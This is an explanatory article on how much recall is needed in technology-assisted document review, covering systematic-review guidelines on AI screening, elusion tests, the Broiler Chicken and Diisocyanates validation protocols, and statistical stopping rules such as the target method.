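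The last studies required most of the reading. In the 41 meta-analyses with at least 20 studies, finding the first 20 relevant studies required reading 5% of the records on average. Recall at that point averaged 57%, and the error was 2.3 points. Reaching 95% recall required reading 49% of the records and reduced the error to 0.1 points.

These figures come from the larger meta-analyses. In small ones, a single study can change the estimate a lot. Norman and colleagues showed this by measuring how much the estimate moved when the last study was added.

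| Studies in the meta-analysis | Largest shift from adding the last study |
|---|---:|
| 5 or more | 16 points |
| 10 or more | 4 points |
| 20 or more | 2 points |
| 50 or more | 1 point |

Only 96 of the 400 meta-analyses had ten or more studies. Norman and colleagues also cite research finding that searching only PubMed changed the conclusions of 36% of randomly chosen reviews but only 11% of those with at least ten studies. The usual change was a loss of confidence in the result.

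The recall needed for stable estimates therefore depends on the number of eligible studies. In these reviews, estimates settled to within about 2 points once reviewers had found roughly 20 studies. A meta-analysis with 100 eligible studies could reach that number at 20% recall, but one with eight could not reach it even at 100%.

This is good evidence that reviewers often need less than 95% recall to estimate a pooled average, but it doesn't show that stopping at 70% is safe. Even under a strict stopping rule, the error in an individual meta-analysis could reach 8 points. The simulation covered only diagnostic tests and measured only the pooled estimates and their margins of error. Reviewers may also be looking for something that appears in a single paper. The EPPI-Centre's *Stopping Criteria for Priority Screening*, a guide from a research unit at University College London, gives the example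 of a paper on a contraindication, a reason why certain patients should not have a treatment. Such a paper might be the most important one in the review even if it hardly changes the average.

The reassuring results also depend on the missed studies resembling the ones reviewers found. They did in the simulation, where the ranked list gave errors much like those of random order at the same recall, but another program might rank studies with unusual results last. Suppose there are 40 equally large trials, of which 28 find a 20% benefit and 12 find none, so the true average is 14%. If the software ranked those 12 last and reviewers stopped at 70% recall, they would report 20%. If they continued to 95%, they would miss only two trials and report 14.7%. Reviewers would have trouble noticing a biased ranking while they screen, but high recall limits the damage. This protection is a stronger argument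 for 95% recall than the average error is.

### What guidelines now permit

Callaghan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that systematic review guidelines did not yet approve of using software to stop screening early. Cochrane's handbook had described ranked screening since version 6.0, but up to version 6.4 it did not recommend stopping before the end of the list. The Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy, mentioned ranking only as a way to screen relevant records earlier. Under PRISMA, a widely used reporting checklist, authors were expected to give details of their automation tools but not to justify a decision to stop.

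The rules have since become more permissive. In October 2025, Cochrane, Campbell, the health research organisation JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence (CEE) issued a joint position statement (Flemyng and colleagues, 2025) that allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour of the review. Authors remain responsible for the result, must keep the software under human oversight, and must report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgments, such as whether a study is eligible. The statement sets no minimum recall and does not mention stopping early.

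The four organisations also support the aims of a more detailed set of recommendations called Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE). According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, a 2026 presentation to a US committee that is updating its own review standards, RAISE first appeared as a single paper in September 2024. Three papers replaced it in summer 2025, and the group has updated them twice since. Thomas and Hair list screening among the uses of AI that authors must validate within their own review, so a developer's results from other reviews are not enough. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a page by a company that sells review software, quotes the guidance as describing the criteria for stopping ranked screening early as "largely overconfident".

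Callaghan and colleagues' statement therefore still largely holds for stopping early. None of the four organisations has endorsed it as a general practice, but reviewers who can show that it is safe in their review now have a basis for proposing it. Guideline bodies are more accepting of a fixed classifier such as Cochrane's. Moberg and Gornitzki report that NICE, which writes treatment guidelines in England, supports using classifiers whose performance is known, and that the German institute IQWiG uses validated ones where they exist. This difference is reasonable because Thomas and colleagues could test one unchanging classifier against thousands of finished reviews, whereas a ranking model is trained anew in each review and nobody knows in advance what recall it will reach there.

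The organisations have also not agreed on how much recall is enough. Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, writes in *Right tool, right job* (2026) that there is no consensus on "good enough" performance. In *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (2025), Flemyng presented a survey of 92 respondents. Their expectations for recall in AI screening ranged from 85% to 92.5%, depending on how the question was asked, but some respondents were confused about what recall meant.

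Cochrane has set working thresholds for one project, CESAR, which will try AI tools in about 15 review updates. It will drop a screening tool if its measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The second test is more lenient when there is little data, because the interval is wider. A tool that found 45 of 50 relevant studies would have 90% recall and an upper limit of about 96%, so Cochrane would keep it. A tool that found 450 of 500 would have the same recall but an upper limit of about 92%, so Cochrane would drop it. Cochrane uses these thresholds to decide which tools stay in the trial, and a team that used them to decide when its own review was complete could end up with recall well below 95%.

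### A target without an opponent

In litigation, the opposing party wants the missing documents and can argue for a higher target, as Lawson did when Spirit AeroSystems proposed to stop at 65%. In a systematic review, the reviewers usually choose the target, carry out the search and decide when it is complete. Doctors and patients bear the loss if a study is missing, but they have no part in the decision.

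That is a reason for someone other than the authors to set a high default, as Cochrane's methods group did for the classifier. The separation was incomplete, though, because two of the classifier's developers, Anna Noel-Storr and James Thomas, also helped write Cochrane's guidance on searching on the group's behalf (Lefebvre, Glanville and colleagues, 2024, *Technical Supplement to Chapter 4*).

Readers of systematic reviews have some protection that litigants lack. Reviewers publish their search methods, so another team can repeat the search and find studies the first team missed. Reviewers also check reference lists and write to researchers in the field, which may recover a study that the software discarded.

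High recall also takes less reviewing time in medicine. An experienced reviewer needs about 30 seconds for an abstract, according to *A semi-supervised approach using label propagation to support citation screening*, though difficult topics can take several minutes. The contract reviewers in *Lawson* needed more than two minutes per document. At 30 seconds per abstract, two people could each screen the same 5,000 abstracts in a combined 83 hours. Reading all 322,000 documents in *Lawson* once would have taken more than 12,000 hours. Many medical teams that distrust their software therefore have time to read the remaining abstracts.

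## Testing what was left behind: elusion samples and stratified validation

Legal teams can rarely read everything that their software ranked low, so they read a random sample of it and estimate how much they missed. Lawyers call this an elusion test. Francis (2021), in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, worked through an example for a federal court that had appointed him, a retired judge, to advise it on a dispute about TAR. In the example, a party has 100,000 documents and wants to reach 70% recall:

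1. It reads a random sample of the whole collection, finds that 3% of the sample is relevant, and concludes that the collection holds about 3,000 relevant documents.
2. It reads the documents that the software ranks highest and pauses when it has found 2,100 relevant ones, or 70% of 3,000. By then it has read 70,000 documents.
3. It draws a random sample from the other 30,000 documents, which are the null set. Reviewers mark 5% of this sample relevant, so the estimated elusion rate is 5%.
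4. It multiplies the elusion rate by the size of the null set. 5% of 30,000 is 1,500 missed documents.
5. It divides the number of relevant documents found by the number found plus the number missed. 2,100 / (2,100 + 1,500) is 58%, so the party has to resume reading.

The general formula is

recall = *F* / (*F* + *e* × *N*)

where *F* is the number of relevant documents found, *e* is the elusion rate and *N* is the number of documents in the null set.

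Recall depends on the number of relevant documents found as well as the elusion rate. Suppose a null set contains 4,000,000 documents and has an elusion rate of 1%, so the party has missed 40,000 relevant documents. If it found 360,000, its recall is 360,000 / 400,000, or 90%. If it found only 10,000, its recall is 10,000 / 50,000, or 20%.

### How much a sample can show

A random sample gives only an approximate elusion rate. If reviewers read *n* documents and mark a share *p* of them relevant, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is roughly

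*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If a team drew many such samples and calculated a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. Suppose reviewers read 2,400 documents from the null set of four million and find 24 relevant ones. The elusion rate is 1%, plus or minus 0.4 percentage points, which puts the number of relevant documents the party missed between about 24,000 and 56,000. Its recall is then between 87% and 94% if it found 360,000 relevant documents, but between 15% and 29% if it found 10,000.

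The formula also shows why the party in Francis's example stopped too early. Its first sample of 2,400 documents contained 72 relevant ones, or 3%, with an interval of 2.3% to 3.7%, so the collection could have held between 2,300 and 3,700 relevant documents. The later elusion test gave an estimate of 3,600, within that range but well above the 3,000 the party had assumed.

Samples of about 2,400 documents are common because standard calculators give that size for a margin of error of two percentage points. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, complain that lawyers often take this to mean that their recall estimate is accurate to within two points. The margin applies to the share of sampled documents that are relevant, and it is largest, at two points, when that share is 50%. In a null set of four million documents, two points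 is 80,000 documents, twice the number missed in the example. The margin is smaller when relevant documents are rare, but nobody can calculate it until reviewers have read the sample.

The formula is unreliable when the sample contains few relevant documents. If it contains none, the calculated margin is zero, which wrongly implies that the party has proved it missed nothing. Statisticians instead use the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the true rate with 95% confidence. If the elusion rate is *e*, the chance that *n* documents include no relevant one is (1 − *e*)^*n*. This bound comes from setting that chance equal to 5% and solving for *e*, which gives approximately 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

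If a sample of 2,400 documents contains no relevant ones, the limit is 0.125%, or 5,000 relevant documents in the null set of four million. A party that found 360,000 relevant documents could then be confident that its recall was at least 98.6%. A party that found 10,000 could have recall as low as 67%, although both parties would estimate their recall at 100%.

Grossman and Cormack give slightly higher limits for an empty sample than the rule of three does, at 0.15% for 2,400 documents and 0.23% for 1,600. Their interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% on one side. Doubling the size of an empty sample halves the limit, but halving the margin of error around a rate such as 10% takes four times as many documents.

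### The *Broiler Chicken* protocol

A larger sample doesn't correct every error in an elusion test. The formula assumes that every document reviewers accepted is relevant. It also omits relevant documents that reviewers read and wrongly rejected, because the null set contains only unread documents.

Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, ordered a test that covers both errors. Grossman, the special master, signed the order with him. It applies once a producing party believes that it has found substantially all the responsive documents. The party divides its collection into three groups and draws a random sample from each:

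| Group | Sample |
|---|---:|
| Documents that the review identified as responsive | 500 |
| Documents that a person read and marked non-responsive | 500 |
| Documents that TAR excluded from human review | 2,000 |

The first group includes privileged documents but excludes attachments that are not responsive themselves. If the party didn't use TAR, there is no third group and the second sample increases to 2,500 documents. A party that considers these samples disproportionate can ask for smaller ones.

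The party mixes the 3,000 documents together and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. The lawyer decides whether each document is responsive without knowing which group it came from or how anyone marked it before. Although these judgments are blind, they are not always independent, because the lawyer may have worked on the original review.

An appendix to the order explains how to turn these decisions into a recall estimate. *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃ are the sizes of the three groups, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ are the numbers of responsive documents that the expert found in the three samples:

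- Responsive documents found: *F* ≈ *N*₁ × *r*₁ / 500
- Responsive documents wrongly rejected: *M* ≈ *N*₂ × *r*₂ / 500
- Responsive documents never read: *U* ≈ *N*₃ × *r*₃ / 2,000
- Recall ≈ *F* / (*F* + *M* + *U*)

If the party didn't use TAR, it leaves out *U* and divides by 2,500 instead of 500 to calculate *M*. Estimating *U* is an ordinary elusion test. Sampling the other two groups as well and combining the results makes this a stratified validation.

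The party then sends its opponent and the special master the recall estimate, a table of the expert's decisions, and copies of any non-privileged responsive documents in the sample that it had not already identified for production. The two sides discuss whether the review is complete, and if they can't agree, the special master decides.

This appendix is the source of Grossman's statement that an estimate of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review. Under the protocol it sets out, a review with a somewhat lower estimate may still be adequate, and one with an estimate in that range or above it may not be. The decision also depends on whether the missed documents are novel and important or merely repeat what the party has already found. If the rejected and unread groups still contain a substantial number of responsive documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the party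 must continue its review and, where warranted, repeat the validation.

The 70% to 80% range assumes this way of measuring recall. Because qualified reviewers often disagree about relevance, even a good review will score well below 100% when a blind expert checks it. A recall of 75% is therefore a strong result under the protocol, but a much weaker one in an elusion test, where the original reviewers may be checking their own work. Parties that negotiate a recall target also need to agree on how to measure it.

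### One review, two recall figures

Douglas Forrest, a discovery specialist, shows how far the two methods can diverge in a hypothetical example in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. A party has five million documents. Its reviewers have read a million of them, and it draws samples of the same sizes as in *Broiler Chicken*:

| | Marked responsive | Marked non-responsive | Never read |
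|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Documents in the group | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Documents in the sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Responsive documents in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated responsive documents in the group | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test uses only the last column and the 250,000 documents that reviewers accepted. It gives 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. The stratified method uses the whole bottom row, which adds up to 605,000, and gives 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. (Forrest's table has two incorrect totals, 530,000 instead of 605,000 and 640 responsive documents in the samples instead of 690. Both percentages are correct.)

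The party would not have noticed the problem from the elusion test's margin of error, which runs from about 71% to 82% and reflects only the chance involved in drawing the sample, not the reviewers' mistakes. The range for the stratified estimate is about 35% to 40%.

Almost all of the difference comes from the rejected documents. Correcting only for the documents reviewers wrongly accepted would lower recall from 76% to 74%. But the example assumes very careless reviewers, since 40% of the documents they rejected were responsive. Grossman and Cormack suggest 10% is more typical. At that rate, the rejected group would contain 75,000 responsive documents and recall would be 59%, still 17 points below the elusion estimate. Forrest has advised plaintiffs' lawyers in several large cases, and plaintiffs usually benefit from stricter tests. The arithmetic is sound, but the example is best read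 as a bad case.

In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) studied a real review for a lawsuit of about $1 billion over the accounts of a failed Irish insurer. Ten barristers searched 169,000 documents with two TAR products, Grossman and Cormack's own and a leading commercial one. The researchers combined 55 document requests into ten broader ones. For each request, the barristers aimed to stop once fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200.

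The researchers then estimated the commercial product's recall in three ways. The original reviewers read an elusion sample, and an independent reviewer read the same sample. An independent reviewer also judged a stratified sample of 5,600 documents without knowing how anybody had marked them. This sample came from eleven groups, defined mainly by which product had retrieved a document and how the reviewers had marked it. The lawsuit settled before the work was complete, so only six requests have all three estimates:

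| Request | Stratified sample | Elusion, original reviewers | Elusion, independent reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

With the original reviewers, the elusion estimate was 16 to 36 points higher than the stratified estimate for five of the six requests and 14 points lower for the sixth. The elusion estimates averaged 70% and the stratified estimates 52%. A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave found a larger gap, with an elusion estimate of 100% and a stratified estimate of 64%.

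For request 9, the number of documents found also suggests that the elusion sample's recall estimate of 91% was too high. Reviewers using the commercial product marked about 1,080 documents relevant, so 91% recall would mean that only about 1,190 existed, but reviewers using the other product marked about 2,400. Some of those 2,400 may have been judged too generously. In the same lawsuit, Harbison, Grossman and colleagues noticed that reviewers who saw mostly relevant documents seemed more willing to accept doubtful ones (*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*).

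Request 9 also shows how much an elusion test can depend on who reads the sample. The recall estimate fell from 91% to 40% when a different person judged the same documents. In a sample of 2,395, the size that O'Halloran and colleagues call typical, the first reader would find one or two relevant documents and the second about 24.

O'Halloran and colleagues give several reasons why elusion tests mislead. One is that reviewers often know the review is nearly over and that the sample isn't supposed to contain anything relevant, which gives them a reason to judge strictly. Harbison and colleagues think this happened with request 6, which was worded so vaguely that reviewers could justify rejecting nearly everything in the sample. The two elusion estimates for that request were 98% and 100%.

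Using an independent reviewer does not solve the problem, and for requests 3 and 7 it gave even higher estimates. No reviewer who knows that every document comes from the null set can judge them blind, which is a good argument for mixing in documents from the other groups. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, likewise argue that a recall estimate is valid only if the judgments behind it are independent of the review.

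O'Halloran and colleagues also object, less convincingly, that when relevant documents are plentiful, an elusion sample can contain many of them and still hardly reduce the recall estimate. But the high estimate may be accurate. If a party has found 40,000 relevant documents and missed 5,000, its recall is 89%.

The stratified figures also need some caution. Harbison and colleagues report the same elusion results but higher stratified recall for five of the six requests, without explaining the difference. Their recall figures for the six requests are 73%, 88%, 54%, 25%, 43% and 59%, which reduce the average gap from 19 points to 13 and nearly eliminate it for request 3. Grossman and Cormack also had an interest in the outcome, since they developed the competing product and helped write both papers. Their interest matters most for the comparison between products, and it doesn't explain why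 two people judging the same elusion sample arrived at 91% and 40%.

### The case for a plain elusion sample

O'Halloran and colleagues want lawyers to stop using elusion tests to validate reviews, and some courts have refused to accept one on its own. But a plain elusion sample is easy to draw, doesn't require a reviewer with special knowledge of the case, and directly checks whether the software ranked many relevant documents too low. A poor result is more informative than a good one, because most known errors push the recall estimate up.

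The *Broiler Chicken* protocol may also be too expensive for smaller disputes. Weiner and Backhouse (2019), in *“Transparency,” “Discovery-on-Discovery” Type Disclosures, and Party-Opponent Validation in eDiscovery*, point out that it came from an unusually large case, about a market allegedly worth more than $30 billion a year, and that the parties had negotiated many of the procedures. They argue that the federal rules do not require anything like it in ordinary lawsuits. The protocol calls for a lawyer who knows the case to read 3,000 documents, which would take 115 hours at the speed of the contract reviewers in *Lawson*, about 26 documents an hour.

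The difference in the amount of reading is smaller than this suggests. In a later version of the protocol, Grossman and Cormack use samples of 400, 400 and 1,600 documents, 2,400 in total, because lawyers already read about that many to validate a review. The first two samples are large enough to estimate each group's share of responsive documents to within five percentage points. The protocol mainly adds work for the expert and any argument with the opponent over the results. A party that couldn't do all of this could still improve an elusion test considerably by mixing in a few hundred rejected documents, since those account for most of the gap in Forrest's example.

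At least one court-appointed official has accepted the simpler test. According to the law firm Sidley, a special master named Favro ordered a plaintiff in a federal case in Illinois to run an elusion test. The plaintiff read 2,397 documents and found two relevant ones (about 0.08%). The defendant later asked for a particular search of the null set. It returned 28 documents, all of which the plaintiff judged relevant.

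The two results are compatible. In a null set of 34,000 documents, a rate of 0.08% would mean about 28 missed documents, and more in a larger set. The sample gave a reasonable idea of how many documents the plaintiff had missed, but it was too small to show much about what they contained. Suppose a null set of four million includes 500 important documents on one subject. A random sample of 2,000 has only about a 22% chance of including any of them. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend searching the null set for specific kinds of documents that the review might have missed. Such a search can't provide a recall estimate, but it can find a small group of documents that a random sample would probably miss.

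### End-to-end recall in *Diisocyanates*

Even a stratified test can overstate recall if it covers only documents that survived earlier filtering. In *Broiler Chicken*, the collection consists of the documents that remain after the party has applied search terms and other limits. The protocol assumes this collection is complete, so it doesn't count relevant documents that the search terms excluded.

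This became a central issue in *Diisocyanates*, an antitrust lawsuit against makers of chemicals used in polyurethane foam. The defendants had collected more than ten million documents. They planned to narrow the collection with search terms, use TAR on the remaining documents until they reached 70% recall, and confirm the result with an elusion test. The plaintiffs instead proposed a stratified sample of 5,000 documents: 500 that reviewers had accepted, 1,500 that reviewers had rejected, 1,500 that TAR had excluded, and 1,500 that the search terms had excluded. Francis noted that the defendants' formula left out reviewers' mistakes and the documents lost to search terms.

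Francis's example can show how much the second omission might matter. The party had found 2,100 relevant documents and missed 1,500, for a recall of 58%. Suppose it had earlier used search terms to exclude another 400,000 documents, and 0.5% of those, or 2,000, were relevant. Its end-to-end recall would be 2,100 / (2,100 + 1,500 + 2,000), or 37.5%. The elusion test would still give 58%, however many relevant documents the search terms had excluded.

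In August 2021 Francis recommended that the court reject both proposals. He considered the defendants' method unreasonable in some critical respects, but thought they should be free to choose another reasonable one. He also concluded that a party's duty to validate its search covers search terms as well as TAR. The defendants had criticised the plaintiffs' test for including the search-term stage. At the hearing they said they intended to include it too, and after Francis's report they committed to doing so.

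End-to-end recall is the right quantity to measure, but it can be very hard to estimate because the documents that search terms exclude are usually numerous and rarely relevant. Grossman and Cormack's later protocol adds a sample of 1,600 of these documents, which they say can provide only a rough upper limit on the number missed. If search terms excluded seven million documents and the sample contained no relevant ones, about 16,000 of the excluded documents could still be relevant. If a party had found 20,000 relevant documents and missed none elsewhere, its recall could then be anywhere from 55% to 100%. Grossman and Cormack advise avoiding search terms before TAR whenever possible.

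The defendants eventually reported recall of 74% to 89%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Special Master Recommends That Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR Process* (2022). Grossman, now the plaintiffs' expert, called the estimates "overly rosy" because the defendants had not used blind, stratified samples. The plaintiffs also complained that three defendants had stopped too early, when 15%, 18% and 19% of the last documents they reviewed were still responsive.

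Francis decided both disputes by looking at the documents themselves. He accepted that the plaintiffs' preferred search terms would have found many more responsive documents. But he recommended against requiring those terms, because the evidence suggested that the extra documents were probably not of high value and that the defendants' terms had covered the critical issues.

Francis recommended, however, that the three defendants that had stopped early resume their reviews and continue until no more than 10% of the documents in the last two batches were responsive. The last documents they had reviewed before stopping included customers' complaints about prices and supply, and communications between competitors. Their content was not entirely new, and individually they might look trivial, but in large numbers they could provide circumstantial evidence of a conspiracy. Under his recommendation,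 either side could still argue for stopping earlier or later based on what the last two batches contained.

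## When to stop reading: stopping rules and their guarantees

An elusion test or a stratified sample estimates recall after a team has stopped reading. A team that uses continuous active learning also needs a stopping rule to decide when to stop. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, describe the aim as predicting when reviewers have read enough to reach their target recall, while keeping the reading to a minimum. These goals conflict because reviewers learn more about the unread documents mainly by reading some of them. *PARIS* (November 2026), a paper on automating systematic reviews, still describes when to stop as a central question.

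Many reviewers use rules of thumb, which require no extra reading but give no assurance about recall. Rules based on a random sample can guarantee a level of recall with a stated confidence, but they require a great deal of extra reading when relevant documents are rare.

### Rules of thumb

The simplest rule ends a review after a fixed number of consecutive irrelevant records, often 50. Suppose reviewers have found 150 relevant records and another 50 remain among 5,000 unread ones, so recall is 75%. If the software's ranking no longer separates those 50 from the rest, each record the reviewers read next has about a 1% chance of being relevant. The chance that the next 50 are all irrelevant is 0.99^50, or 61%. Requiring 200 in a row cuts this to 13%, but the count restarts after each relevant record, so the review has many chances to stop too early.

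Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested the rule on 21 finished reviews, mostly medical, whose relevant records they already knew. They simulated each review 100 times with a target of 95% recall. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved an average of 41% of the reading but missed the target in 39% of the simulations. Stopping after 200 in a row was also unreliable.

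Legal teams often watch the share of relevant documents in each batch instead. The barristers in the Irish insurance case aimed to stop when it stayed below 5% for three batches, and Francis recommended a limit of 10% in *Diisocyanates*. At 10%, reviewers are reading about ten documents for each relevant one, so it may be sensible to ask whether continuing is worth the expense. But 10% does not correspond to any particular recall. In the simple cost model used earlier, where 80% of the first documents are relevant, batches reach 10% when recall is 87.5%. If only 20% of the first documents are relevant, perhaps because the subject is vague, they reach 10% when recall is 50%.

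*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) compared several rules on 45 topics in a collection of about 160,000 news articles. Each topic was run from ten different starting articles, in batches of 200. One rule stopped the review at the first batch with 20 or fewer relevant articles, and its recall typically missed a 70% target by about 50 percentage points (the root mean square error). Waiting for three more batches reduced the error to 35 points. The rule does especially badly when relevant documents are rare. One topic had about 340 relevant articles, so a first batch containing 15 of them would have ended the review with recall below 5%.

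Another rule looks for the bend, or knee, in a graph of relevant documents found against documents read. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens. In 2016 Cormack and Grossman, in *Engineering Quality and Reliability in Technology-Assisted Review*, proposed comparing the rate of finds before the bend with the rate after it:

ρ = [Rel(*i*) / *i*] ÷ [(Rel(*s*) − Rel(*i*) + 1) / (*s* − *i*)]

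Here *s* is the number of documents read so far, *i* is the number read at the bend, and Rel(·) is the number of relevant documents found by a given point. The review stops once reviewers have read at least 1,000 documents and ρ is at least 156 − min(Rel(*s*), 150). The threshold for ρ is therefore 6 for a review that has found 150 or more relevant documents, and 136 for one that has found only 20.

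Suppose reviewers find 800 relevant documents in the first 2,000 and 199 in the next 3,000. Then ρ is (800/2,000) ÷ (200/3,000), or 6, and they stop, having found 999 relevant documents. If another 1,000 relevant documents describe the same events in words that the model has not learned to recognise, recall is about 50%. Blair and Maron's searches failed for much the same reason.

The knee rule was nevertheless among the better rules in Yang and colleagues' tests. Its typical error was 18 points at 70% recall, the level Cormack and Grossman had designed it for. On average, it required 2.4 times as much reading as stopping at the ideal point. A more cautious variant, the budget method, had the same typical error but required four times the ideal amount of reading.

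### The SAFE procedure

Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, combine several rules of thumb to reduce the risk of stopping too early. They discussed a draft with 26 specialists and users of screening software, and settled on four phases:

1. Reviewers label a random sample, for example 1% of the records, and make sure that it includes at least one relevant record. They use the sample to train a model and to make a rough estimate of the total number of relevant records.
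2. They read the records in ranked order until they have found every key paper that experts named beforehand, read at least twice the estimated number of relevant records, read at least 10% of the collection, and found nothing relevant in the last 50 records.
3. They switch to a different kind of model, which ranks the unread records again, and continue until they reach another run of 50 irrelevant ones.
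4. An independent screener rechecks the rejected records that are most likely to be relevant, with the same limit of 50.

Researchers already use the procedure. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a review of research on detecting lies from language, followed it for the initial screening of titles and abstracts.

The conditions in the second phase give less protection than their number suggests. The requirement to read twice the estimated number of relevant records exceeds the requirement to read 10% of the collection only when estimated prevalence is above 5%, so it adds nothing in most medical searches. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, 150 of them relevant, and reviewers have found 110 after reading 1,000. The other 40 make up about 0.4% of the unread records. If the model can't recognise them, there is an 80% chance that the next 50 records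 are all irrelevant. The second phase could then end at 73% recall if the key papers were among the 110.

Changing the model is a better safeguard, because the second model may rank highly some records that the first ranked low, but the third phase still ends after the same short run. Boetje and van de Schoot stress that their cut-offs are only examples and advise a longer run in medicine, where missing any study may be unacceptable. They acknowledge that they did not compare the procedure with other stopping rules.

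### Estimating the total first

Reviewers can instead estimate the number of relevant documents from a random sample drawn at the start, then stop when they have found the target share of that number. Lawyers call this the countdown method. In Francis's example, it led a party aiming for 70% recall to pause at 58%.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen calculated how often the method works for a collection of 20,000 documents, 500 of them relevant. A random sample of 1,000 contains 25 relevant documents on average, but a few more or fewer change the estimate considerably. In 48% of samples, the estimate is so low that reviewers stop before they reach 95% recall. In another 29%, it is so high that they never find 95% of the estimated number and read the whole collection. They reach the target and save some reading in only 23% of samples.

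The margin of error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen cite a project with 804,919 records, where a sample gave an estimate of 400 relevant records, plus or minus 451. To narrow that margin to 5% of the estimate, the team would have had to read 638,323 records, so the software could have saved them little reading.

### The target method

Cormack and Grossman's target method uses a random sample without estimating the total number of relevant documents. Before the main review, a reviewer reads randomly chosen documents until finding ten relevant ones. The team then conducts its ranked review without giving the software any information about those ten, and stops when it has found all of them again.

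Suppose the review has found a share *r* of the relevant documents. The probability that it has found a randomly chosen relevant document is *r*, so the probability that it has found all *n* randomly chosen ones is about *r*^*n*. At 70% recall, the chance that it has found all of ten randomly chosen relevant documents is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. A team that waits for all ten therefore has less than a 3% chance of stopping before it reaches 70% recall.

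For 95% confidence, *r*^*n* must be no more than 0.05, which means that

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*r*).

The smallest sufficient number for 70% recall is nine. Cormack and Grossman fixed the number at ten and used a slightly cautious approximation to prove the 70% guarantee, but ten are enough to guarantee about 74%. Higher targets require many more, and the random reading needed to find them is roughly *n* divided by the prevalence:

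| Recall guaranteed with 95% confidence | Relevant documents needed | Random documents to read at 10% prevalence | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 80% | 14 | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 90% | 29 | 290 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 95% | 59 | 590 | 5,900 | 59,000 |
| 99% | 299 | 2,990 | 29,900 | 299,000 |

The target method still needs far fewer documents than a precise measurement of recall, because it establishes only that recall has passed a certain level. Yang and colleagues note that an estimate accurate to within five percentage points requires about 385 relevant documents, or a random sample of 38,500 at 1% prevalence.

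The guarantee holds however badly the software ranks the documents, and none of the rules of thumb has this property. With a poor ranking, the team reads more documents before it finds the ten, but its recall does not fall.

The method is much less useful in small reviews. One of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test collections, from computer science, had only 47 relevant records among 5,999, so a team could not find 59. Finding 30 would be enough to guarantee 95% recall, because 30 is most of the total, but the team would have to read about 3,750 records at random to find them before starting the ranked review.

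### Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen propose a stopping test that doesn't require drawing a sample beforehand. Reviewers read in ranked order until they think they are nearly finished, then read the remaining records in random order. As they go, they test the hypothesis that recall is still below the target, and they stop when they can reject it with enough confidence.

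Suppose reviewers found *F* relevant records during the ranked stage and left *N* records unread. They then read *n* of those at random and find *k* relevant ones. If recall is still below the target *T*, the *N* records must have included at least

*K* = (*F* + *k*) / *T* − *F* + 1

relevant ones, rounded down. The next step is to calculate how likely reviewers would have been to find so few if there really were *K*. Because they never draw the same record twice, the number they find follows the hypergeometric distribution, and the probability of finding *k* or fewer is

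*p* = Σ C(*K*, *x*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *x*) / C(*N*, *n*), summed from *x* = 0 to *k*,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If *p* is below 5%, reviewers can stop with 95% confidence that they have reached the target.

For example, reviewers want 95% recall from 10,000 records. They find 190 relevant records in the first 2,000 and leave 8,000 unread. *K* is 190/0.95 − 190 + 1, or 11, so if they have missed the target, at least 11 relevant records remain. When a random sample contains no relevant records, *p* is approximately (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*. This falls below 5% after about 1,900 sampled records. Reviewers can then stop, having read about 3,900 records and saved 61% of the work. If the sample contains one relevant record, *K* rises to 12 and they have to sample about 2,700 records before they can stop.

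The test needs a large sample when a collection has few relevant records. In the computer science review, the software had helped to find 45 of the 47 relevant records within the first 970 records, so recall was already above 95%. To prove this, reviewers would have had to rule out three or more relevant records among the remaining 5,029, which would have taken a random sample of nearly 3,200 with no relevant records in it. In a medical review of proton beam therapy, which had 240 relevant records, they would have had to rule out 13 or more among the remaining 3,369, and a sample of about 690 with no relevant records would have been enough. In practice, both samples would probably have had to be larger, because they would have included some of the relevant records that remained.

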